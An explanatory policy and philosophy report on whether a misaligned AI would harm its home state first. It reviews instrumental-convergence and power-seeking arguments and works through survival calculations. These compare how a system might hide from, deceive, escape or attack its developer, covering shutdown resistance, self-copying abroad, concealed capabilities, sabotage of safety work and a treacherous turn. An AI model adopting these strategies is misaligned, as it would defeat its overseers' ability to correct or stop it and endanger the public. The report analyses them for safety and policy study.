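# Would a misaligned AI harm the state that built it first?

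## The claim and the terms it needs

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developer did not intend and would not approve. Such goals can arise because developers train a system on data and feedback and cannot fully predict or control how it will behave, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by over 100 experts. The fear that people could lose control of their machines goes back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Much of the writing on the subject is about what would happen to humanity. A narrower question is whether the harm would begin in the country that built the system.

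The strongest form of the claim is that a misaligned AI will attack the country that built it before it attacks any other, and will hurt that country most. The engineers who can shut the system down or retrain it work there, as do the officials who can order them to and the operators of the data centers, the buildings full of networked computers on which such systems run. Few people elsewhere have comparable means to stop it. On this view, a government that wins the race to build the most powerful AI will be harmed first, and its rivals are safer for having lost because they can't shut the system down.

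People who urge rival states to cooperate often tell them that losing control of AI threatens them all alike. Whether that is true affects what the United States and China can expect from the formal AI dialogue and emergency incident channel discussed in Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). If a misaligned AI would first harm the state that built it, each government has a selfish reason for caution whatever its rival does, but if the harm would fall mainly on others, a government may be tempted to race ahead.

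Versions of the claim have already reached governments. The businessman Elon Musk said he had warned senior Chinese leaders that a "digital superintelligence", an AI far beyond human ability, could take control of their country from the Communist Party (Chowdhury, *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders that if a 'digital superintelligence'...*). "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," Musk said. His warning leaves open whether China would lose power before anyone else did.

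The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) comes closer. It warns Americans that an AI told to hack enemy servers might hack its owner's servers instead, because that would be the most convenient way to seize its own reward function, the rule that scores its behavior. It also warns that an AI told to design biological weapons might release plagues in its owner's country. Only the hacking example includes a reason why the damage would happen at home. The essay compares misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad, but it concludes only that the builders are "just as likely to get hurt as their opponents", which falls short of the strong claim.

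### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the reasoning behind the strong claim is this:

1. A misaligned system benefits from staying in operation, because it can pursue its goals only while nobody stops or corrects it.
2. Those best able to stop it are its developer, the authorities of the developer's country and the data centers it runs on.
3. It will therefore act against them first.
4. The damage will therefore fall first, and most heavily, on the developer's country.

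Step 1 applies instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Step 2 is a factual claim about machines, companies and laws that anyone can check country by country. The difficult parts of the argument are the two inferences marked by "therefore".

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) presents the usual reasoning for the first three steps. It gives two reasons why misaligned AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems that match or surpass people at nearly all mental tasks) would take power at humanity's expense. People with the power to disable or fix such systems would probably use it, which gives the systems an incentive to disempower people. Many kinds of power, such as military power, are also zero-sum, so one side can gain only what another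 loses.

Only the incentive to disempower whoever might shut the system down points toward the state that built it, because it singles out the people best placed to do so. Competition over zero-sum power sets a system against whoever holds the power, which could be a foreign army or a foreign bank. In both cases, the party at risk is humanity in general. The four-step argument needs a more specific reason for the system to act against one group now and leave the rest for later. It also has to show that the system would act on its incentive. A system may have good reason to want its overseers out of the way but a better reason to leave them alone for now, if moving against them would alert them.

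Steps 3 and 4 therefore need separate evidence. The evidence for step 3, which is about conduct, would be a record of what AI systems do when somebody is in a position to stop them. Step 4 is about consequences and would need a record of where losses occur. A system might act against its developer by quietly altering a log file, without causing measurable harm to the developer's country. Or it might never act against its developer and still do most of its damage in that country, because most of its users live there.

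### Misaligned AI and loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment broadly, as an AI's tendency to act against the intentions, values or norms of its developers, its users, a particular community or society as a whole. This definition is too broad for a question about states. An AI weapon that obeys its government's order to attack a neighbor would count as misaligned, because it acts against the intentions of nearly everyone in the neighboring country, even though it does exactly what its makers built it to do. The harm it causes abroad is not evidence of whether a system that acts against its developer's intentions would harm its builders. This report therefore uses the narrower definition given at the start, which measures a system against its developer's intentions alone.

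An AI system can acquire the wrong goal in two common ways. In goal misgeneralization, it learns the wrong lesson from its training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In goal misspecification, the developer rewards an imperfect stand-in for the real aim, such as answers that convince a human judge rather than correct ones. Saying that an AI has "goals" need not imply that it has an inner life. Bengio and colleagues define even deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about whether the system is conscious.

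The same report separately defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An example would be a system that had copied itself onto so many machines in so many countries that nobody could find and stop every copy. The report's glossary words the second condition a little differently, as "no clear path to regaining control". If a government could regain control only by switching off every data center on its territory, the path would be clear but extremely costly, so the situation would count as loss of control under the first wording but not the glossary's.

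A definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) diverges further. Under it, control is lost when a model departs so far from its authorized constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. Suppose a developer can no longer control a system running in a foreign data center, but the local police could still cut the power. The institute's condition appears to hold because the operator has failed, but the condition in the *International AI Safety Report* does not, because someone still has control. The report's wording, with "anyone", is more useful here because the question is about several states with different powers over the same machines.

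Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. A developer may notice that a system is misaligned and switch it off within the hour. Conversely, a person who thinks AI should be free of human control could instruct a system to escape, and the system would be obeying by escaping. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. Misalignment can supply only the propensity. A misaligned system could therefore do real damage to its developer's country even if no one had lost control of it in the full sense.

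The report also separates out passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. The four steps do not apply here because nobody acts against anybody.

### Weights, home state and hosting state

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in a file and largely determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computers can run the model. If a thief copies the weights to a server abroad, the stolen copy will keep working even if the developer shuts down every machine it owns.

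The home state is the state where the developer is based. A hosting state is any state where the computers running the system are located. These are often the same state, but if a company based in Canada runs its model in a rented data center in Norway, Canada is the home state and Norway is the hosting state. Canadian officials can give orders to the company, and Norwegian officials can send someone to the data center.

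Step 2 of the argument lists the data centers alongside the developer and its government as if all three were in one country, but in the Canadian example they are spread across two. A system that acted against everyone able to stop it would have targets in both countries, and the argument alone does not settle which country it would target first. Each new copy of the weights may also add another hosting state with the power to shut that copy down, and it reduces what the home state can achieve by shutting down the system within its own borders.

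### Obstacle, target and victim

An obstacle is an actor able to stop the system or block its aims. A target is an actor the system acts against, openly or covertly. A victim is whoever is harmed, whether or not the system acted against them. In the strong claim, all three are the same party, but in ordinary crime they can easily be different parties.

Suppose a burglar's local police know his face, so he drives to another town and steals a bicycle that a householder had borrowed from a friend. The police at home are his obstacle, because he went elsewhere to avoid them. The householder is his target, and the friend who lost the bicycle is the victim. Someone who correctly understood that the burglar fears his local police could still wrongly predict that he would attack their station.

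The same pattern could occur with an AI system. Suppose a misaligned system could pursue its goal better on computers that its developer does not monitor. It breaks into a university's machines in another country and overloads them, destroying patient records that a hospital in a third country stored on them. The developer is the obstacle, the university is the target, and the hospital is the victim. The home state suffers embarrassment at most.

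A case that fits the strong claim is just as easy to construct. If a system disables its developer's monitoring software and wrecks a month of the company's work in the process, the developer is obstacle, target and victim at once. So the distinction does not refute the claim, but the claim's supporters have to show that obstacles usually become targets (step 3) and that the targets, or their neighbors, usually become the victims (step 4).

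Step 4 also jumps from harm to a company to harm to a country. A developer may have foreign shareholders and customers on every continent, so some of the losses from an attack on it may fall outside the home state. A state can also lose a company's services for a week without what its citizens would call a national disaster.

### First harm and largest harm

"First, and most heavily" combines a claim about when a state is harmed with a claim about how much. A misaligned system could shut down a laboratory's computers in the state that built it on a Monday, costing a few million dollars, and by Friday copies of it could have stopped the ports and payment systems of a country that had no part in building it. The home state would then have been harmed first but only lightly, so a government that knew only that its state would be harmed first would know little about how severe the harm would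 be.

The amount of damage depends on circumstances that are not necessarily linked to where the developer is based. Bengio and colleagues name three features of a system's surroundings that influence how severe a loss of control could be. These are criticality, meaning how important the systems it interacts with are, such as power grids or financial networks; access, meaning the channels through which it can affect the world; and permissions, meaning what its operators authorize it to do. An imported AI system put in charge of a country's electricity supply rates high on all three, while the same system may rate low in the country that built it if it is used cautiously there. To the extent that builders are also the earliest and heaviest users of their own systems, the home state is more exposed, but because it uses the systems rather than because it built them.

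"Most heavily" can mean the largest total loss or the largest loss relative to a country's size. A large, rich home state might lose more money than any other country, while a small country loses a far greater share of its income.

Hypothesized losses of control vary in severity, spread and speed, and experts disagree over whether the worst of them, human extinction, is plausible. If it happened, no state would suffer more than another in any sense that mattered to its government. The home state might still be harmed first, by years or by minutes, but that order would matter only if other states had enough time to respond.

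## What instrumental convergence implies about the nearest threats

Instrumental convergence, which step 1 of the argument applies, predates the AI systems people now apply it to. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk from March 2008, AI researcher Steve Omohundro explained it with a chess-playing robot. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and however engineers built the system. A chess robot can't play once someone turns it off, so it will give any action that lets this happen a very low value and try to prevent it. More time, energy and matter would also help it, as they would help with almost any goal. Omohundro concluded that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

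*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, adds the roboticist who tries to unplug the chess robot. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. This is a small-scale version of the four-step argument, in which the builder is both the obstacle and the target.

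The 2008 talk, however, also describes a robot that responds to the same danger by copying itself onto other people's machines. The robot gets around the roboticist without harming them, and the owners of those machines become the targets. The goal of playing chess doesn't favor either response, so the choice depends on which is easier. The drive for resources also directs harm away from the builder and toward whoever has the resources, since Omohundro's systems do not "particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them.

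The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. The instrumental convergence thesis adds the prediction that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means would help with a wide range of goals. Bostrom listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

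Bostrom considered keeping the same goals more fundamental than survival for software, because a program can copy itself exactly. Anyone who can cut the power can stop a system, but only someone with the weights, normally the developer in the home state, can retrain it to have different goals. A system that protects its goals therefore has a particular reason to be wary of its developer. But a system with copies running abroad loses little when the developer shuts down the copies at home, so it has less reason to fight over them.

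Bostrom also wrote that an agent calculating the decimals of pi would have a reason, in many situations, to "eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". The threats here are human beings in general. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* suggests, with many hedges, that the default outcome of creating a machine far more intelligent than people is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity or of its future prospects. Bostrom does not rank one group of people above another as a threat in either work. He warned in 2012 that the thesis does not make an agent's specific actions predictable, and acting against one particular country first would be a very specific action.

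### A theorem about shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves part of the instrumental convergence thesis mathematically for Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward.

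A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can choose between two actions. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other lets it go on to any of four other end states and remain there. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and an observer who knows nothing about its reward function treats every ranking of the five outcomes as equally likely. Shutdown is therefore the best outcome in one case in five. In the other cases, one of the four other end states is best, so the optimal policy starts by avoiding shutdown. If there were 99 other end states instead of four, shutdown would be best in one case in a hundred.

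This agent places no value on being switched on. Shutdown is better than A alone half the time, but it usually isn't the best outcome available, because it is only one outcome and it rules out all the others.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent can do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down gets 0.5 on average, because it must accept whatever number its state received. An agent at the junction gets 0.8, the average of the highest of four such numbers, so staying on counts as seeking power in this technical sense.

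The proof does not need the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A gives a reward function that makes staying on best. Staying on is therefore optimal under at least half of the possible reshufflings of the rewards, which is the theorem's sense of "most reward functions." The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where the "game over" screen is one final state among thousands. Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, including functions unrelated to the game's usual score.

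This model has only one agent. Other people are part of its environment, and their behavior is built into the rules for what happens next. Nobody in the small case is trying to push the agent toward shutdown, so it has nobody to overcome. Turner and colleagues introduce people only afterward, when discussing what the result might mean. They imagine designers who could deactivate a misbehaving agent, and conclude that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The designers are the obstacle here because they hold the switch in this example, and the theorem would apply equally well if a foreign army held it.

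The paper conjectures that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but says it is not yet formally understood "if, when, or why" such policies disempower others. Its main theorem also concerns where agents tend to end up, not how they get there. An agent could reach its preferred end state by obeying its designers for years.

### Ranking the threats

A calculation with invented figures can supply the missing step. Suppose that in any given year a misaligned system's developer has a 0.5 chance of stopping it, its home state has a 0.2 chance and a rival state has a 0.05 chance, and that the three chances are independent. The system survives the year only if all three fail, so its chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.38. The table shows how that figure changes if one of the threats disappears.

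| Threat removed | Chance of surviving the year | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | – |
| Developer | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Home state | 0.475 | 0.095 |
| Rival state | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Removing the threat from the developer doubles the system's chance of survival. Removing the threat from the home state raises that chance by a quarter, and removing the threat from the rival raises it by about a twentieth. This order depends only on how likely each actor is to stop the system, so anyone who can estimate those chances can rank the threats without knowing the system's final goal.

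The "nearest" threat to a misaligned AI is the actor most likely to detect its misconduct and stop it, which need not be the geographically closest one. Suppose a rival state has missiles a few minutes' flight from the data center and would certainly succeed if it tried to destroy it, but its officials have only a one-in-twenty chance of learning that anything is wrong. The rival's chance of detecting and stopping the system is then 0.05. If the home state would notice the problem only a quarter of the time but succeed in four out of five attempts to stop the system, its chance is 0.2, which makes it the nearer threat. Developers rank high largely because they see the system's behavior every day.

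In this example the developer is a much greater threat to the system than the government is, although the strong claim is about harm to a country. The gap widens if officials depend on the developer for information. If stopping the developer from noticing anything also halves the government's chance of stopping the system, from 0.2 to 0.1, the system's chance of survival rises to about 0.86 without any action against the government. Other assumptions would change the order. A government that ran the project itself might be the greatest threat, and a foreign state that hosted the system and had a 0.3 chance of stopping it would rank above the home state.

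How much a system gains by removing a threat also depends on how long it needs to survive. If the same risks are spread evenly over the year, the system has a 98.2% chance of surviving any one week, and removing the developer's threat raises this only to 99.5%. Over five years, removing that threat raises its chance of survival from below 1% to about 25%. A system would therefore gain very little by acting against anyone during a week-long task, but a great deal if it had plans for the next decade. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation likewise applies to goals that extend some way into the future.

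The calculation assumes that removing a threat takes no effort or resources and always works, and it leaves out retaliation, which could leave the system worse off. Even without those complications, it measures only how much the system would benefit from being rid of each actor, not whether it would try to remove them. Critics of the thesis have concentrated on that second question.

### Thorstad's objection

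The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that some things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom's wording treats the second claim as a consequence of the first. Thorstad argues that it doesn't follow, because agents have more than one goal. For example, Thorstad could achieve many things with more money but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter.

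Arguments that AI will permanently disempower humanity need an even stronger premise, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue instrumental goals, such as getting money, so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that most people want to be paid for their work, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Evidence that agents want money does not show that they would try to take over the world.

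The survival calculation belongs under Goal Realization. It shows that a system would be more likely to survive if its developer did not interfere. A system that gave enough weight to the law, or to its developer's wishes, could recognize this advantage and still leave the developer alone.

#### The argument from misalignment

One could defend Catastrophic Goal Pursuit by arguing that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that these two claims use "misaligned" in different senses. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The second claim requires agents that treat human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, or that value some other goal so highly that it easily outweighs the harm. Ordinary imperfections in training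 don't show that developers will produce agents like these.

Thorstad is also unpersuaded by the familiar examples of training gone wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumors to test treatments. Thorstad answers that the real cases mostly involve very simple agents, and that Russell's case assumes a system too crude to understand what people mean. Language models understand human morality and instructions well, and training on a wide range of situations should make gross misunderstandings rarer. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed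 up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That refusal is weak evidence. A model can give the right answer to a question about its conduct and still act differently when someone is about to stop it mid-task, so tests of behavior under threat of shutdown matter more than interviews. But Thorstad's main complaint does not depend on GPT-4o. It is that anyone who infers catastrophe from misalignment has to say how severe the misalignment would be, and why. The same demand applies to the home-state argument, since a misaligned system could be as harmless as the green tea enthusiast.

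#### Three objections to the theorem

Thorstad first objects that Turner and colleagues' result concerns avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs agents that set out to disempower humanity. Shutdown avoidance becomes important once there is already reason to think a system is dangerous, because people may then be unable to simply turn it off. But it is not itself a reason to think the system is dangerous. Power in the theorem's sense is not such a reason either, since an agent well placed to achieve its goals might use its position to benefit humanity or save the whales.

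Another objection is that a trivial change to the model reverses its conclusion. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around forever but never leave. In the small case, suppose Dreamland has sixteen states and the other path still leads to four. Dreamland then contains the best outcome in sixteen cases out of twenty, so the method that predicted resistance to shutdown in 80% of cases now predicts that 80% of agents will choose Dreamland. A defender could accept this, but then the danger has an easy fix. Or a defender could reply that an intelligent agent would see the sixteen states as much the same as being switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy for that reply, but it means that counting states is not a good guide to what agents would do.

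Finally, Thorstad argues that reshuffling an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. In one example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at –100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but Thorstad was never likely to become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of reshufflings that favor a crime without making Thorstad any more likely to commit one. Likewise, training may make some values far more likely than others, however many alternatives are possible in theory. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier working paper, makes the related point that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but replied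 that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

### What random desires would favor

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, reaches a similar conclusion while granting Bostrom more. Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, called Sia, might have desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks which choices ordinary decision theory would lead Sia to make. Like Thorstad, Gallow separates the value of having something from the wisdom of pursuing it, because pursuing it has downsides. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but becoming one would take more time than the money is worth. If Sia's only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery.

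Gallow proves that for any two options in a single decision, Sia's random desires are equally likely to favor either one. But Sia is still somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose acts that give it more options later. These tendencies can be slight. In one example with three options that differ only in how much they leave to chance, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow finds no comparable tendency toward survival or gathering resources, and notes that if Sia is a new and disruptive presence, staying alive may leave more to chance than dying would.

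The fork example shows where Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues. Sia is as likely to prefer shutdown to A as A to shutdown. But Sia can reach four of the five end states only by staying on first, so the tendency to keep choices open favors staying on. The tendency to leave less to chance may favor shutdown, because shutdown is the most predictable outcome. In an online discussion, Gallow replied "I've no idea" when asked which tendency would win in a particular case.

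Desire preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms. On Gallow's results, Sia might have no general reason to fear a police officer who cuts the power, yet still have some reason to avoid engineers who want to retrain it. It would then resist the company more than the state. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, disputes even desire preservation, arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational in pursuing its goals without trying to preserve them.

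### How defenders can reply

Gallow's result about pairs of options is less damaging to the case for convergence than it looks, because any two complete plans can be equally likely to come out ahead while nearly all the best plans begin with the same step, such as staying switched on. Advocates of convergence care about that shared step. They can also object that Gallow draws Sia's desires at random, so that how much it likes one possible world gives no clue to how much it likes another. Real agents tend to value similar worlds similarly. For example, an agent that wants a million paperclips will probably also like a world with a million and one. Gallow agrees that this assumption is the one to challenge, but asks critics which distribution of desires they would use instead.

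Turner has responded to a different weakness, the theorem's reliance on perfectly optimal agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, examines a range of decision-makers, including random ones and ones that learn from experience. This makes the mathematics more relevant to real AI systems, which are rarely optimal. Thorstad nevertheless groups the paper's result with the theorems built on the original model and expects many of the same criticisms to apply.

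Turner has since become one of the original theorem's harsher critics. In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a plain-language companion to the paper, Turner calls that account "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects that it is badly unrealistic about what reward functions do in training. It treats reward as something the trained agent tries to maximize, but in practice reward is a signal that shapes the agent, and the agent may end up pursuing something else. This criticism doesn't apply to Omohundro's informal argument, which starts from whatever goal the system actually has.

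In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may be of limited help in predicting behavior. Without knowing an agent's goals, an observer often can't tell which of its options would give it more power. The claim predicts behavior better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

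Tarsney's version of the instrumental convergence thesis is worst at predicting the behavior of weaker systems that their developers could still switch off. This is a problem for the home-state argument, because the order in which an AI deals with obstacles matters most for those systems. An agent close to absolute power has few obstacles left, so the order matters less.

### How much of the thesis the home-state claim needs

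The claim that a misaligned AI would act against its builders first does not require Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Steps 1 to 3 require only limited resistance to shutdown, meaning that the system prefers staying on strongly enough to take some action against the people most likely to stop it. In Thorstad's comparison, this can be closer to fiddling an expenses claim than to robbing a bank. For example, a system that does not aim to rule the world might still alter a monitoring log so that it could finish its task.

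Step 1 requires only shutdown avoidance, so it isn't weakened by Thorstad's complaint that Turner and colleagues prove nothing more. The Dreamland example and the objection to reshuffling values are more serious because they undermine the theorem as evidence that a real system would avoid shutdown at all. Without the theorem, supporters can still rely on Omohundro's informal argument, which is sound but predicts resistance only when the system has no stronger reason to accept shutdown. Developers can try to train such a reason into the system, but only evidence from actual systems can show whether they have succeeded.

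Step 4 requires more than resistance to shutdown, since mild resistance will probably cause only mild harm. For the home state to suffer most heavily, the system would have to protect itself in ways that seriously harm other people, and most of that harm would have to fall in the developer's country. This premise claims less than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since it concerns one country and not all of humanity, but it faces the same challenge from Thorstad. Its supporters have to explain why the system would give so little weight to the damage.

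They also have to explain why the AI would choose a damaging method. In the survival calculation, hiding its conduct well enough to cut the developer's chance of stopping it from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the AI's chance of surviving the year from 0.38 to 0.57, and it would not have to destroy anything.

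## Hiding, capturing, escaping or attacking: what a system gains from each

A misaligned system trying to keep itself running has four ways to deal with the people who could stop it. It can hide its conduct from them, win their trust and use them for its own ends, escape their reach by running a copy of itself on computers they do not control, or attack them by wrecking their equipment or harming them directly. Step 3 of the home-state argument infers that the system will act against whoever could stop it, as if attack were the natural choice.

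| Course | Who bears the harm | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | Perhaps nobody at first, then whoever relies on work the system has corrupted | Wherever people use that work | Late |
| Win trust and use it | The developer's customers and competitors, and in the end perhaps the developer | Wherever the developer does business | Late |
| Leave | Owners and users of the computers the copy moves to | Often abroad | Soon after the escape |
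| Attack | The developer, its government and people nearby | Mostly the home state | At once |

Only an attack reliably harms the home state straight away, but it looks much less attractive to the system once the government's reaction is included. In the earlier calculation, the system had a 0.38 chance of surviving the year, and removing the developer doubled that to 0.76. That assumed no reaction, but a government that sees a leading AI company crippled will look for the cause. If openly disabling the developer raises the home state's chance of stopping the system from 0.2 to 0.9, while the rival state's chance stays at 0.05, the system's chance of survival falls to 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, a quarter of what it was before the attack.

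An open attack is therefore worthwhile only if the government reacts weakly. It beats doing nothing if the home state's chance stays below 0.6, and it beats careful hiding, which gave 0.57, only if that chance stays below 0.4. The system could instead disguise the attack as an accident. That would give it the full 0.76 if the disguise held and 0.095 if it failed, so hiding would still be better unless the disguise had at least a 71% chance of holding.

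### Hiding and leaving

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues in general terms that a system optimizing for some objective has an incentive to conceal that objective until people can no longer interfere. The system may also act while it hides. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes "early undermining", in which a system still under human control works to weaken that control. It might plant security holes in the company's code, or produce safety research that will fail in ways that help it later. Such a system covertly targets its developer, and the rest of the country notices nothing.

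Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect even less than that. Developers try to trick their models into revealing misalignment, so a model can rarely be sure that an opportunity to misbehave is real. A model that fakes good behavior to gain power later might avoid all misconduct until it was extremely confident that nobody would catch it. In that case, it would do nothing against its developer while the developer could still stop it, which is when step 3 predicts that it will act.

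Systems that mean no harm may also hide their capabilities. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI as two parties that bargain over resources while the AI grows more capable. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs are fairly rare. A capable system then gains by appearing weaker if it gives up less than (1 − η)V by doing so, where V is the value it places on continuing to operate and η is the chance that an evaluation exposes the concealment. With V at 100 and η at 0.3, it hides if it gives up less than 70. This condition applies to both aligned and misaligned systems that value continuing to operate, so concealment alone doesn't show that a system is misaligned.

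A system can spread its risk by copying itself abroad. Suppose it keeps running at home, with its 0.38 chance of surviving the year, and also places a copy on a poorly monitored foreign computer, where the chance is 0.4. If the two outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − (0.62 × 0.6), or about 0.63. That is slightly better than careful hiding at home, but the true figure would be lower because a developer that found the foreign copy would look harder at the original. The owners of the foreign computer would be the first to lose anything.

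In a more ambitious version, the system finds a government to protect it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines a superintelligent system that sends its source code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and promises to help them dominate the world. A foreign power that accepted might well harm the home state eventually, but it might harm its other enemies first.

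A system that has not left its home state also risks cutting off its own supplies if it attacks that state. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala (2016) points out that an AI dependent on electricity from human-run power plants gains little by destroying civilization if it can't build or run plants of its own. The more precisely it can confine the harm to its opponents, the more willing it will be to attack. A system that runs only in its home state's data centers therefore has more reason to spare that state's power grid than any other country's. Copies abroad would weaken this reason. Sotala adds that an AI in immediate danger of destruction might attack even if it was unsure that it could rebuild.

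### When waiting stops paying

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, gives the best-known account of an AI that waits before attacking. In Bostrom's story, years of experience with driverless vehicles and military robots convince people that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a far more advanced AI in a closed environment. The smarter it gets, the better it behaves, so they let it out. The AI then makes what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

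In this story, the AI deceives researchers who work in the home state. But an AI that waits until "the sponsor and everybody else will be unable to resist" does not need to start with the home state. Other governments would have little more time to prepare than the home state.

In one of Bostrom's examples, the AI does harm its builders first. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and it starts by giving useful answers and earning money. Once it is capable enough, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. The sponsor is the first victim because the AI's goal is about the sponsor, not because the sponsor can switch the AI off. A system with a goal about customers in general would harm them wherever they lived.

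How long a system should wait depends on three numbers. Let p₀ be its chance of success if it acts now, p₁ its chance if it acts later, and d the chance that somebody catches it in the meantime. Waiting is better if

(1 − d) × p₁ > p₀.

Suppose p₀ is 0.2 and p₁ is 0.6. If d is 0.3, waiting gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, more than twice the chance from acting now. If d is 0.8, waiting gives only 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the system does better by acting now. The two choices are equally good when d is two thirds.

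Exposure is only one of the dangers that d has to cover. *Can the AI afford to wait* mentions developers who change the model with alignment techniques, or who abandon it because a better one comes along or the board has fired the chief executive. People might not care if one unintelligible goal replaced another, but the change would be catastrophic to the AI.

Rival AIs also give a system reason to act sooner. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, considers two systems that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer either prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so a system may act despite a low chance of success if it expects that chance to fall. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many misaligned systems of modest ability rebel because each suspects that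 a more capable one exists somewhere. Society contains them, but only after catastrophic damage. Many actors built these systems, so the damage would not fall on a single home state.

A system that its developer is about to expose has the most reason to strike early and at home. The rule for waiting determines only when it acts. Its target depends on its situation, and here the investigators are the developer's staff and most of the machines within reach are the developer's. This is the most plausible setting for step 3, but the attack would probably fail because the system has to act with a 0.2 chance of success instead of waiting for 0.6. The home state could therefore be the first victim without being the worst hit, though Sotala warns that even a premature takeover attempt could kill hundreds of millions of people. The system could also use its remaining time to copy itself elsewhere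 instead of attacking.

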